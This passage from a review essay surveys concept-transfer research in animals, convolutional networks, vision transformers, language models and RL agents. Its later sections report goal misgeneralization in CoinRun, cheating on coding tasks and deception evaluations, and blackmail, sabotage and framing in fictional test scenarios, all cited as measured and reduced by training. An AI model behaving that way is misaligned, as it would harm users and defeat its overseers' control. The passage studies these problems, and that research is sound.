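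A tester who stopped after eight pictures would have concluded that pigeons lack the concept, but continuing to 256 would have reversed that conclusion. The verdict therefore applies to a learner after a particular course of training, and failure after narrow training is weak evidence of what the learner could acquire. For instance, the RAVEN-trained networks that failed on new forms of sameness had been trained only on rules that apply along a row.

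Transfer also depends on the species. *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* reports that magpies and Clark's nutcrackers, both members of the crow family, transferred partly to new pictures after training on only eight. The magpies reached full transfer at 128 pictures, as the monkeys did. In *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016), each doubling of the training set raised the nutcrackers' accuracy on new pictures by about the same amount.

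The order of training may also explain part of the difference between species. The Wright Lab, which ran many of these experiments, concludes that pigeons need more pictures because learning the task with only a few interferes with what they learn later. If so, pigeons that started with a large set instead of eight pictures might need fewer than 256.

### Full transfer from three cartoons

Transfer does not always require a large training set. Katz and colleagues describe an experiment by Wright in which pigeons learned to match cartoons of an apple, a duck and some grapes. Pigeons that had to peck the sample 20 times before choosing transferred fully to new cartoons, while those that pecked it once or not at all did not transfer.

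Wright's unsuccessful birds had apparently learned each display as a single picture. The three cartoons can form 12 displays, and he used only six of them in training. A pigeon with the rule "if the sample is a duck, choose the duck" would also succeed on the other six. The birds that had pecked once or not at all knew all three cartoons but failed on these six displays, which were a simple variant test. They also failed the test with new cartoons.

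The extra pecks presumably made the birds look at the sample for longer. But pigeons in the same/different task also had to peck the upper picture 20 times, and they did not transfer after training on eight pictures. Katz and colleagues list several differences between the two tasks that might explain this, but have not determined which ones matter.

### Responding to overall variability

Some same/different experiments use displays of many items instead of two. Pigeons learn, for example, to distinguish 16 identical symbols from 16 different ones, and they transfer this to new symbols. They may be judging the variability of the whole display without comparing any two items. Entropy is a measure of variability:

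H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the items that are of kind i. Sixteen identical symbols have an entropy of 0 bits, and 16 different ones have an entropy of 4 bits. Two identical symbols also have an entropy of 0, but two different symbols have an entropy of only 1 bit.

A bird that responds "different" when entropy is high and "same" when it is low should have trouble with two different symbols, because their entropy is 1 bit, which is closer to the 0 bits of identical symbols than to the 4 bits of 16 different ones. Katz and colleagues report that pigeons trained on displays of 16 symbols gave fewer "different" responses as the number of different symbols fell. On displays of two, they either performed at chance or tended to respond "same".

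Testing on new symbols could not have revealed this, because entropy does not depend on which symbols appear. A rule that answers "different" only when entropy is high fails on two different items, and Katz and colleagues argue that a proper same/different test must use pairs. Their own pigeons learned with pairs and passed. But a bird that detected small amounts of entropy would also pass, because the entropy of a pair is zero exactly when its items match.

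Such a bird may also not differ much from a person. *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks* found that a measure of how uniform a display looks can predict people's responses in a same/different task. If people rely on something similar, sensitivity to variability alone cannot show that an animal lacks the concept. The pigeons trained on 16 symbols failed with two, which is better evidence that they lacked it.

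### Budgerigars trained on size or colour

The kind of difference shown in training can matter as much as the number of examples. In *Stimulus-dependent emergence of understanding the 'same–different' concept in budgerigars*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained ten birds to choose two figures of the same size over two of different sizes, and another ten to choose two discs of the same colour over two of different colours. Each group had only eight training problems.

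The researchers then tested the birds on other properties, including shape and number of dots. For shape, the correct pair might be a large and a small lightning symbol, and the wrong pair a large lightning symbol and a small musical note. Birds trained on size had to choose the pair that was more alike, even though its symbols differed in size, like those in the pairs that had earned nothing in training.

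Only five of the ten birds learned the size task, but as a group these five did better than chance on every new property. All ten birds learned the colour task. As a group, they chose correctly in 67% of trials with new colours and 56% of trials about size, but did no better than chance on the other properties. Only one of the ten succeeded on all five tests.

Song and colleagues conclude that the training material determines whether a budgerigar learns the relation or a perceptual similarity. Selection may explain part of the difference between the size-trained and colour-trained birds, because the five birds that failed to learn the size task took no transfer tests and may have been the less able half of their group. If we count them as failures, at most five of ten birds transferred broadly after training on size, compared with one of ten after training on colour. With groups this small,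 that difference could be due to chance.

### Convolutional networks around 2018

A neural network that starts from random settings has learned nothing before the experiment, so researchers know its complete training history. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture and were then the standard kind for recognising images.

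The researchers first trained nine such networks on each of 23 visual puzzles. The networks learned many puzzles about position, such as judging whether the largest of three shapes lies between the others, but did worse on all those about sameness. One of the hardest was to decide whether one shape is a mirror image of another. The best network was still close to chance after a million examples, while people in an earlier study had needed about six.

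The puzzles differed in their pictures as well as their rules, so Ricci and colleagues used a single set of pictures for two tasks. The pictures usually contained two small square patterns of black and white cells. One network had to classify the patterns as identical or different, and another had to classify their arrangement as horizontal or vertical. The networks always learned the arrangement task quickly and came close to 100% accuracy. On the sameness task, more than half of the training runs never beat chance when the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, even with 20 million training images. The pictures can't explain this difference, because both tasks used the same ones.

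The researchers also varied the size of the patterns and of the pictures. A 3 × 3 square of cells allows 2⁹ = 512 patterns, and a 7 × 7 square allows 2⁴⁹, or about 560 trillion. Larger patterns did not make the task harder, so the networks were not memorising patterns. Larger pictures, which allow more arrangements of the two patterns, did make it harder. Ricci and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to subtract one region of the picture from another and needed a separate filter for each arrangement.

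These experiments measured how well networks learned, not how well they transferred what they had learned. In a follow-up led by Junkyung Kim the same year, the group found no transfer to new objects after hundreds of thousands of training examples. Ricci and colleagues contrast this with other researchers' finding that newborn ducklings could learn sameness from a single example.

Larger networks later did better, but only on familiar kinds of pictures. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) summarises a 2022 study in which Puebla and Bowers tested several convolutional networks, including large ones. The networks did well on new pictures that resembled the training pictures, but much worse on substantially different ones, even though the relation was the same. The 2025 paper argues that such networks can learn the relation through meta-learning,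 in which a network practises on many small tasks so that it can learn new ones more easily.

### Pretrained networks

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, obtained much better transfer from networks that had already learned from other images. They made four sets of pictures, each showing two objects that were either identical or different:

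- squiggles, which are closed outlines of random shape;
- handwritten characters;
- shapes with colours and textures;
- photographs of real objects on a white background.

Each set had 6,400 training pictures made from 1,200 objects, and the test pictures used 100 other objects. Networks that started from random settings performed at chance on new squiggles, as in the earlier studies. The table shows the accuracy of a vision transformer, a network that can relate any part of a picture to any other. It had first been trained with CLIP, which teaches a network to match pictures with their captions. Each figure is the median of five runs.

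| Trained on | Squiggles | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6% | 97.7% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Characters | 55.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 91.2% |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0% | 55.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs | 50.0% | 68.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

After training on squiggles, the network scored above 96% on every kind of picture. After training on photographs, it was perfect on new photographs but performed at chance on squiggles. All four training sets had the same number of objects, so variety as it was defined for the pigeons, by the number of different objects, cannot explain the difference.

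Networks probably relied on colour or texture in the set of coloured shapes. Different objects in that set always differed in shape, colour and texture at once, so a network could get every answer right by comparing colours. That doesn't work for squiggles, which are all drawn in the same black line. Tartaglini and colleagues found that vision transformers generally compare colour or texture, and learn to compare shape only when the training pictures lack both. The same difficulty may explain why most of the budgerigars trained on colour failed on the other properties.

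The scores of 50% slightly understate the network's ability. A network can give matching pairs higher internal scores than non-matching ones and still give the same answer every time, because all the internal scores fall on the same side of its cut-off. Tartaglini and colleagues found that this explains some of the failures but not all of them.

The medians also don't reflect how much worse one of the five networks trained on squiggles did on the other kinds of pictures, though the runs differed only in their random seed. In another test, on photorealistic pictures of three-dimensional objects, the best networks reached up to 90% without training on such pictures.

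These results disprove the claim that standard networks cannot learn a sameness relation that transfers. But they do not show that 1,200 squiggles are enough to teach it. Before the transformer had any same/different training, a simple classifier trained on its internal state could judge new pairs of the same kind as the classifier's training pairs with 80% to 100% accuracy. CLIP training had evidently taught the network much of what the task needs, and nobody had kept pairs of matching objects out of that training. So the network, like a foraging bee and unlike a network trained from scratch, may have encountered matching objects before the experiment.

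### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have tested this concept less systematically in current models that take both pictures and text. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given the leading models a plain same/different test across several kinds of material, like the one Tartaglini and colleagues gave smaller networks.

The closest study is *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), which tested models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, among others. The models had to find the same shape when its orientation, material and surroundings changed, or the same texture on a different object. The study reports that they all lacked some of the most basic abilities this requires. Its models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. On ConceptARC-100, "same and different" was still among the weakest concepts for the best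 open models in 2026, though those tasks also require drawing a whole grid.

A wrong answer from such a model may come from its vision. *Forgotten Polygons* (2025) found that the image-processing part of each open model represented triangles and squares distinctly but often grouped less common shapes together. A model that represents a heptagon and an octagon almost identically will tend to judge them the same even if it has the concept of sameness.

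Perception has improved unevenly since then. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) tested four small open models that had to answer without reasoning first. They scored at least 98% on matching features to the right objects and at least 90% on spatial relations. They scored between 72% and 87% on judging number, where guessing gives 50%, and between 73% and 81% on recognising partly hidden shapes, where guessing gives 25%. A same/different test would therefore be less limited by these models' vision if it used clearly visible objects in different positions rather than partly hidden ones.

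The training is the harder part of the bee experiment to reproduce, because a tester can generate squiggles that no model has seen but cannot find a model of this kind that has never compared two pictures. For a model that also accepts sound, the nearest equivalent would be to show it pairs of matching and non-matching pictures, labelled only with two made-up words, and then ask which word applies to a pair of tones.

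## Training in one setting and testing in another

Researchers cannot undo a large model's pretraining, but they can control its later training. They train it on material they made themselves, then test it on other material that shares only the concept. Experiments on bees used a similar design, training them on colours and then making them choose between gratings. It is hard to show that the shared concept produced any improvement on the test, because extra training can help a model in other ways.

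### Task A, then task B

*Does Deep Learning Learn to Abstract?* (An, Lin and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem with two tasks, A and B, that follow the same abstract rule but share no symbols. For example, task A might include changing "ab" to "AB", while task B applies the same rule to different symbols. Memorising what to do with "ab" does not help a model with task B, but learning the rule gives it a head start.

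The gain from task A is

Δ(A ⇒ B) = acc(A ⇒ B) − acc(↑B),

where acc(A ⇒ B) is the accuracy on B's test after training on A and then on B, and acc(↑B) is the accuracy after training on B alone. B's training examples must be too simple to teach the whole rule, because otherwise there would be no room for a gain.

A gain could also come from practice with long inputs or with the format of the answers. An and colleagues therefore added a contrast task C, which uses the same symbols as A but a different rule. If such practice explained the whole gain, training on C would improve performance on B as much as training on A. The difference Δ(A ⇒ B) − Δ(C ⇒ B) estimates how much the rule shared by A and B contributed.

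In the experiment, the abstract rule was a grammar. The models had to translate English-like sentences into a notation that lists each action and its participants. Task A kept the grammar of task B but replaced its words with others from a word list. The training sentences for B had at most two layers of nesting (as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat slept"), and the test sentences had up to 12. In a second test, modifying phrases were attached to the subject of a sentence, although in training they had modified only objects. Task C used the same words and input sentences as A but reversed the order of the parts in the output.

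The table gives the average accuracy on the two tests for two early language models, T5 and GPT-2, and for copies of them that started from random weights.

| Model | B alone | A, then B | C, then B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 18.7% | 71.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-2 | 8.0% | 47.9% | 8.1% |
| T5, random start | 4.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-2, random start | 5.1% | 6.8% | 4.7% |

Task A raised T5's accuracy by 53.2 points, and task C lowered it by 2.7. Practice with long sentences cannot explain the gain, since C gave the same practice. Earlier training still helped when An and colleagues reversed the word order within each clause but left the chain of clauses alone, which is evidence against the objection that C's conflicting word order cancelled a general benefit. The gain was smallest when they changed the nesting, as one would expect if the models were reusing the grammar.

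The copies that started from random weights scored over 98% on new examples of task A but gained at most two points on task B. Their failure to transfer was therefore not visible in their held-out accuracy. In the pretrained T5, the benefit to task B reached 90% of its eventual level about 48,000 training steps after accuracy on task A did, so a tester who stopped once the model had mastered A would have underestimated what it could learn.

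A and B differ only in their words, so this is a variant test. It is unusually strict because all the words change. The same design would work for a cross-domain test if B used the concept in different subject matter.

### Removing a concept from half of the training data

Researchers can remove a concept from the training data instead of adding one. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) did this with computer-drawn scenes of simple objects, in which the colour, shape, size and position of every object are known. The models learned to draw scenes from descriptions, and also to describe scenes and answer questions about them. In one run, the researchers removed everything yellow from the drawing data but left it in the question-answering data, then asked the model to draw yellow objects. In another, they removed it from the question-answering data instead. For comparison, they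 trained one model with yellow in both kinds of data and another with yellow in neither.

Colours and shapes did not transfer in either direction. For example, a model trained to answer questions about yellow objects drew them no better than a model with no training on the concept. Spatial relations, sizes and numbers transferred in part from answering questions to drawing. A model trained on groups of four or more objects only through questions drew them more accurately than a model without that training. Learning to draw helped a little with questions about number and hardly at all with the rest.

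Some of the failing models had still learned something useful about colour or shape. The researchers trained them for another 2,000 steps on data that included the missing concept and measured how fast they improved. Models that had drawn a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than models that had not been trained on it, and their accuracy averaged 13 to 27 points higher over this period. Answering questions about a colour gave no such advantage in learning to draw it. A model that scores no higher than the untrained comparison may therefore have knowledge that it cannot yet use in the new task, and measuring relearning speed is one way to detect it.

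Some of the smaller differences may be noise, because the study used a single random seed and 100 test items per concept. Its default model also uses an image encoder pretrained on other images, so even when yellow was left out of the model's training data, its encoder had probably been trained on some yellow images. The comparisons are still fair as long as every model uses the same encoder.

### Agents trained in one environment

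An agent is a system that acts in steps and sees the result of each one. Researchers often train language-model agents by reinforcement learning in a simulated environment, such as a web shop. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models in one of five environments at a time and tested them in all five:

- WebShop, where the agent finds a product that fits a description;
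- SearchQA, where it answers questions with a search engine;
- TextCraft, where it makes items by Minecraft's recipes;
- ALFWorld, where it does household chores through text commands;
- BabyAI, where it moves around a grid world.

Training carried over well to other tasks in the same environment. After training on only the easier WebShop tasks, the seven-billion-parameter model improved from 17.4% to 77.5% on the harder ones. The table shows this model's scores in all the environments. Scores on the diagonal are for the environment it was trained in.

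| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

Agents gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment they had practised in and 3.4 points in the others. More than 60% of the net gain in the other environments came from BabyAI, where scores rose whether the agent had practised shopping, searching, crafting or chores. Those tasks share no obvious concept with BabyAI's task of moving around a grid. The agents had probably picked up general habits, such as replying in the required format and using the feedback from each step. These habits help in BabyAI because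 it lists the valid actions at every step.

The 18-point gain on WebShop after training on SearchQA looks more specific, since both environments require searching. Xi and colleagues describe an untrained agent that pasted the whole shopping request into the search box, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details. They attribute the large drop on WebShop after BabyAI training to the agent's having come to depend on a list of valid actions, which WebShop does not provide. But the smaller, three-billion-parameter model gained 13 points on WebShop after the same BabyAI training, more than the eight it gained from SearchQA. Neither explanation accounts for that, and it would take repeated training runs to find out how much of the pattern is chance.

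Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training in one environment mostly lowered scores in others. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in ALFWorld, WebShop, SciWorld (experiments in a simulated laboratory) or Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), with three seeds each. From one of their two starting points, scores rose by an average of 36 points in the training environment and fell in all 12 tests in other environments, by about four points on average.

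The different starting points may explain why one study found small gains and the other small losses. Liu and colleagues' model had already trained on transcripts from three of the four environments, so further training could teach it less about formats and make it forget more. Xi and colleagues started with general-purpose models without this training. The studies also used different models and some different environments, so this is only one possible explanation.

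One result from the second study is harder to explain if the agent uses the same concepts across settings. SciWorld requires the same kind of object handling as ALFWorld, in a laboratory instead of a house. Yet training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on Sokoban lowered it only to 13.0%.

Two changes that left the tasks the same helped preserve the agent's performance in other environments. Liu and colleagues added irrelevant text to what the agent saw during training, such as a household scene with a shopping page on a monitor. This raised the combined score in the other environments by a relative 6% to 43%. Step-by-step reasoning also helped: the agent trained in ALFWorld solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks when it reasoned before acting and 1.0% when it did not, although its gain in ALFWorld differed by only nine points. Neither change taught the agent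 a new concept, so much of what carries over between environments seems to depend on how an agent reads its surroundings and works towards an answer.

Neither study had an equivalent of contrast task C. For agents, this could be an environment that has the same commands, reply format and length as the training environment, but whose tasks do not need the concept. If practice there helped as much as practice in the training environment, the gain would come from habits rather than the concept.

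### CoinRun

In the examples so far, systems that failed to transfer did worse at their tasks. An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but use them for a different goal. The best-known example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), which used the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward.

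During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so reaching the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Moving the coin is a simple variant test that distinguished the two goals. The agent's success rate alone would have been misleading, because an agent on its way to the end often runs into the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent had closed only 8% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and it may have done so just by dying or getting stuck less often.

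"Go to the end" could mean reaching the wall that stood beside the coin in every training level, or simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with levels whose end wall the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. A separate part of the network, which estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. The part that chose actions had thus learned to move right, while the part that estimated reward had learned to use the wall as a substitute for the coin.

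The agent went for the coin far more often when 2% of the training levels had it in a random place, and more often still when that share was larger. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

Such variety does not always work so quickly. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is probably because going to the corner still brings the agent close to any cheese placed near it, so the shortcut remains useful.

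Sometimes the training doesn't determine the right answer. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines, and nothing in the training showed whether colour or shape mattered.

Talk of an agent's "goal" may seem to claim too much, so Langosco and colleagues gave it a definition. They ask which kind of model better predicts the agent's path τ: a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward, or a mixture of devices that follow fixed responses. If the reward earned is low but

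p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

the system is competently pursuing something other than the intended reward. In a small grid world, where they could compute both sides, the method gave a 99.99% probability of an agent for a path that led reliably to the old location of the goal. For a path that got stuck it gave 6.7%. They concede that the calculation is impractical in large environments, including CoinRun.

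The distinction matters for safety because an incompetent system can do harm only by accident, whereas a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. CoinRun is a toy case, and its agent was a small network that knew only this game. But the agent failed even though the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, because the training levels did not distinguish that goal from another.

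### Whether trained values carry over

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a model to be honest or careful, because they can give examples from only some of the situations users will bring. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by replacing 5% of a model's training with conversations about health and rewarding traits such as truthfulness and caution about risks. A comparison model received ordinary training with the same amount of computing power.

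The health-trained model was then tested on 19 evaluations that had nothing to do with health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. It did better on 17 of them, with 14 of those gains significant, and did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 percentage points. On one set of programming problems that create an incentive to cheat, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

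Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a control that resembles contrast task C. They trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven. The conversations alone therefore do not explain the improvement. The control used conversations from many domains, so it does not directly test the health-only result.

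The gains are too broad for a single concept to explain. A model that learns to admit doubt about a medical claim might well become more honest in other fields, but it is less obvious that it would also refuse to cheat on code. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that training strengthens tendencies that affect many kinds of behaviour. Pretraining presumably gave the model many examples of honesty and caution, so the reward may have made it act on these ideas more often without teaching them.

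Training in settings unlike the test can even work better than training in similar ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, wanted to stop Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional scenarios where an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Training on about 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

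Training on three million tokens of quite different material produced the same improvement. The material consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice but took no action. The model trained on them also did best in a broader assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on near-copies of the test scenarios had improved the test result without a matching improvement elsewhere. Using material unlike the test scenarios was not enough by itself, since the rate of misbehaviour was 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit its written principles.

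Models trained on the same examples can learn different values if their earlier training differed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Llama model on the same chats about cheese, which included a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Such preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things or for American things. Before the chats, they had trained one copy on documents that explained the preferences by affordability and the other on documents that explained them by attachment to America. After the chats, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

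The chats were ambiguous in the same way as a coin placed at the end of every level, and the documents determined which value the model learned from them. The documents named the values, so the models did not have to infer them from the chats about cheese. But the documents had a weaker effect without those chats, so the chats contributed too. Li and colleagues used the same method against harmful behaviour by agents, training only on documents and single-turn chats. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another.

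It is hard to predict which values will move together. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on 49 values, one at a time, and tested each model on 66 values in scenarios where two values conflict. Let a be the share of cases in which the original model acts on a given value, and a′ the share after training on another value. They defined the effect as

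G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if a′ ≥ a, and (a′ − a)/a otherwise.

If training on one value raises support for another from 60% to 80%, G is 0.5, because the increase closes half of the remaining gap to 100%. If support falls from 60% to 30%, G is −0.5.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted G, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best measures based on the models' internal activations, recorded while they processed examples of each value in use, reached 0.45. No such similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89. A tester who checks only values that sound related to the trained one will therefore miss many effects of training.

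## Telling a missing concept from a harder question

When accuracy falls after a change, the solver may lack the concept, or the new questions may be harder for some other reason. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, describe two such reasons. In an arithmetic test, larger numbers make the arithmetic harder. Putting the same sums into a story adds a task demand, a challenge unrelated to the ability the tester wants to measure, because the solver must also understand the story. A tester has to allow for both before concluding anything about a concept.

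The table gives cases from all seven groups of experiments. Assigning the levels takes judgement, and two of the changes could count as either level 1 or level 3.

| Solver and test | What changed | Level | Accuracy (change in points) | Was difficulty controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Relation Network, matrix puzzles | Sizes or shades above the training range | 1 | 69.3% → 17.2% (−52.1) | No |
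| Wild Relation Network, matrix puzzles | First rules about the colour of shapes | 2 | 59.1% → 12.5% (−46.6) | Yes, by training on such rules |
| Eight open models, ConceptARC | New tasks for the same concepts | 2 | 54.4% → 31.2% (−23.2) | No |
| GPT-5.4, ARC tasks it had passed | Five uses of a rule, once each | 2 | 100% → 74.5% (−25.5) | Yes, by repeating one use five times (−20.2) |
| GPT-4o, letter strings | Keyboard symbols instead of letters | 1 or 3 | 85% → 48% (−37) | Partly, by human scores (+1) |
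| GPT-4, digit matrices | Blank in a random cell | 1 | 81.0% → 47.7% (−33.3) | Partly, by human scores (+5.6) |
| GPT-4, digit matrices | Symbols instead of digits | 1 or 3 | 81.0% → 79.2% (−1.8) | Partly, by human scores (−1.1) |
| GPT-4o, school arithmetic | New names and numbers | 1 | 95.0% → 94.9% (−0.1) | Partly, by the size of the numbers |
| o1-mini, competition mathematics | A change that defeats the old method | 2 | 94.3% → 78.5% (−15.8) | Partly, by simple changes (+0.7) |
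| Honeybees, matching | Gratings instead of colours | 3 | About 75% → 75% (0) | No drop to explain |
| Vision transformer, same/different | Photographs after training on squiggles | 3 | 99.6% → 96.7% (−2.9) | Yes, by training on photographs |
| Vision transformer, same/different | Squiggles after training on photographs | 3 | 100% → 50% (−50) | Yes, by training on squiggles |
| T5, translation into a notation | Extra training on the same grammar in other words | 1 | 18.7% → 71.9% (+53.2) | Yes, by extra training on another rule (−2.7) |

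### How much of each drop was difficulty

Some of these controls let us estimate how much of a drop in score comes from harder items. The vision transformer trained on photographs scored no better than chance on squiggles, but a copy trained on squiggles scored 99.6% on new ones, so little of the drop can come from the difficulty of the items. The same is true of the colour puzzles, because Barrett and colleagues' network could often solve them once its training included them. The networks that failed may still have had the concept but not used the relevant feature.

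The control that Beger and colleagues ran accounts for about four-fifths of GPT-5.4's 25.5-point drop, which leaves roughly five points for inconsistency between uses.

The estimate for o1-mini is rougher. The annotators deliberately made many of the hard versions more complex, for example by raising the degree of a polynomial or choosing a number too large for checking every case. Huang and colleagues blamed 40% of errors on memorisation. If that share held for the whole drop, memorisation would account for about six of the 16 points. The share comes from only 20 errors, so anything from three to ten points would be plausible.

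The drop on ConceptARC has no control, but *ConceptARC at Scale* provides an indirect check by reporting results for two small networks, VARC and the seven-million-parameter TRM. Both learned only from the new tasks, so neither had a language model's training. Both almost completely failed on "order" (0.10% and 0.03%), which was also one of Qwen3.5-27B's weakest concepts, so those tasks are probably hard for many kinds of solver. "Same and different" was Qwen's second-weakest concept but ranked near the middle for both small networks, so part of that difficulty may be specific to language models. This is weak evidence because the small networks scored so low overall.

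### Whether the levels form a ladder

GPT-4's results on digit matrices do not fit a ladder of levels, in which each step up would lower accuracy further and a solver that passed at one level would also pass at the levels below it. Moving the blank, a level-1 change, lowered accuracy by 33 points. Replacing digits with symbols lowered it by two points, though new notation can count as a new domain.

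The two sets contained somewhat different mixtures of puzzles, because the symbol set has no progressions. Lewis and Mitchell also compared puzzles with the same number of rules. Moving the blank lowered accuracy substantially in every group, while using symbols lowered it slightly, and only on puzzles with logical rules.

Readers who consider the symbols a level-1 change can look at other cases. The Wild Relation Network lost more accuracy on values outside its training range (level 1) than on rules about a new attribute (level 2). With the same two kinds of picture, the vision transformer lost three points at level 3 in one direction and 50 in the other. A level therefore has no fixed difficulty, and a tester has to measure the order of difficulty for each solver and pair of materials.

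Bigger changes could still be harder on average. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 where to put the fingers for chords on guitars and ukuleles with altered tunings, and its accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one. But GPT-4 did better on a popular alternative guitar tuning than on the other altered ones, so familiarity can matter more than distance. None of the studies in the table tested one solver at all three levels with difficulty held constant, so the usual order is unknown.

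### Control items and subtraction

A control item has the same extra demands as a test item but can be answered without the concept. The comprehension checks that Wu and colleagues introduced differ because they are much simpler than the task by design. They can show that a model has misread the instructions, but not how much a long or unusual question lowers accuracy.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has the concept of a successor in a scrambled alphabet. A control item could use the same alphabet, prompt and string length but ask the model to swap the first two letters, as in k w b f → w k b f. Hodel and West already used a similar puzzle, removing a repeated letter, which does not require a successor. GPT-3 did about as well on it in the scrambled alphabet as in the ordinary one, so the unfamiliar alphabet in the prompt was not enough to make it fail.

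The choice of control depends on what the concept includes. Webb and colleagues regard finding a letter's position as an extra demand, so their control item could ask for it. Lewis and Mitchell treat understanding "next" as part of what the puzzles test, so correcting for scores on a control item that asked for the next letter would remove some of the ability they wanted to measure.

Once there are control items, the calculation is short:

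unexplained drop = (drop on test items) − (drop on control items).

If a change lowers accuracy from 85% to 50% on test items and from 95% to 80% on control items, the unexplained drop is 35 − 15 = 20 points.

The control drop and the test drop have to come from the same model. Hu and Frank gave models of different sizes the same questions under heavier and lighter demands. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to find the price of the coat. Under the heavier demand, the model had to write the answer, $1.50. Under the lighter one, the researchers only checked whether it gave that answer a higher probability than the tempting wrong one. Across several kinds of question, the gap between the two methods was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. Subtracting a large model's control drop from a small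 model's test drop would therefore remove too little of the effect of the heavier demand.

Subtraction also works only if the extra demand lowers performance by the same amount with or without the concept. A model may be able to handle a long prompt and find a successor separately but fail when it has to do both. The drop left after subtraction would then include the effect of combining the two, and the tester would overestimate how much of the concept is missing.

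### Matched item sets

A tester can try to keep difficulty equal from the start instead of subtracting it afterwards. Ricci and colleagues did this most directly, by using the same pictures for a sameness task and a task about arrangement. When the items have to change, the tester needs to know which features affect difficulty.

In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) sorted the features of 99 simple tasks by whether they should affect difficulty. The tasks came from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for a reward in a simulated arena. The reward's size and distance should affect difficulty, but whether it is on the left or the right should not. Two agents had similar overall success rates, but one was reliable when rewards were large and close, while the other was unpredictable and did better with rewards on its left than on its right. A matched set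 would keep size and distance the same in both versions of a test, so that only the irrelevant feature differs.

Existing collections often make matching difficult. In the Animal-AI tasks, rewards behind the agent tended to be farther away (a correlation of 0.66), so the effects of the two features are hard to separate. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing within a solver's known limits. For example, a test of whether an agent understands that hidden objects still exist should hide them where the agent can reliably go.

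If no exact match exists, the tester can vary the difficulty of both versions and compare the results. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 add numbers of two, three and four digits. As the numbers got longer, its accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in other bases. They take this as a sign of memorisation, because length should not make recalled answers much harder to produce.

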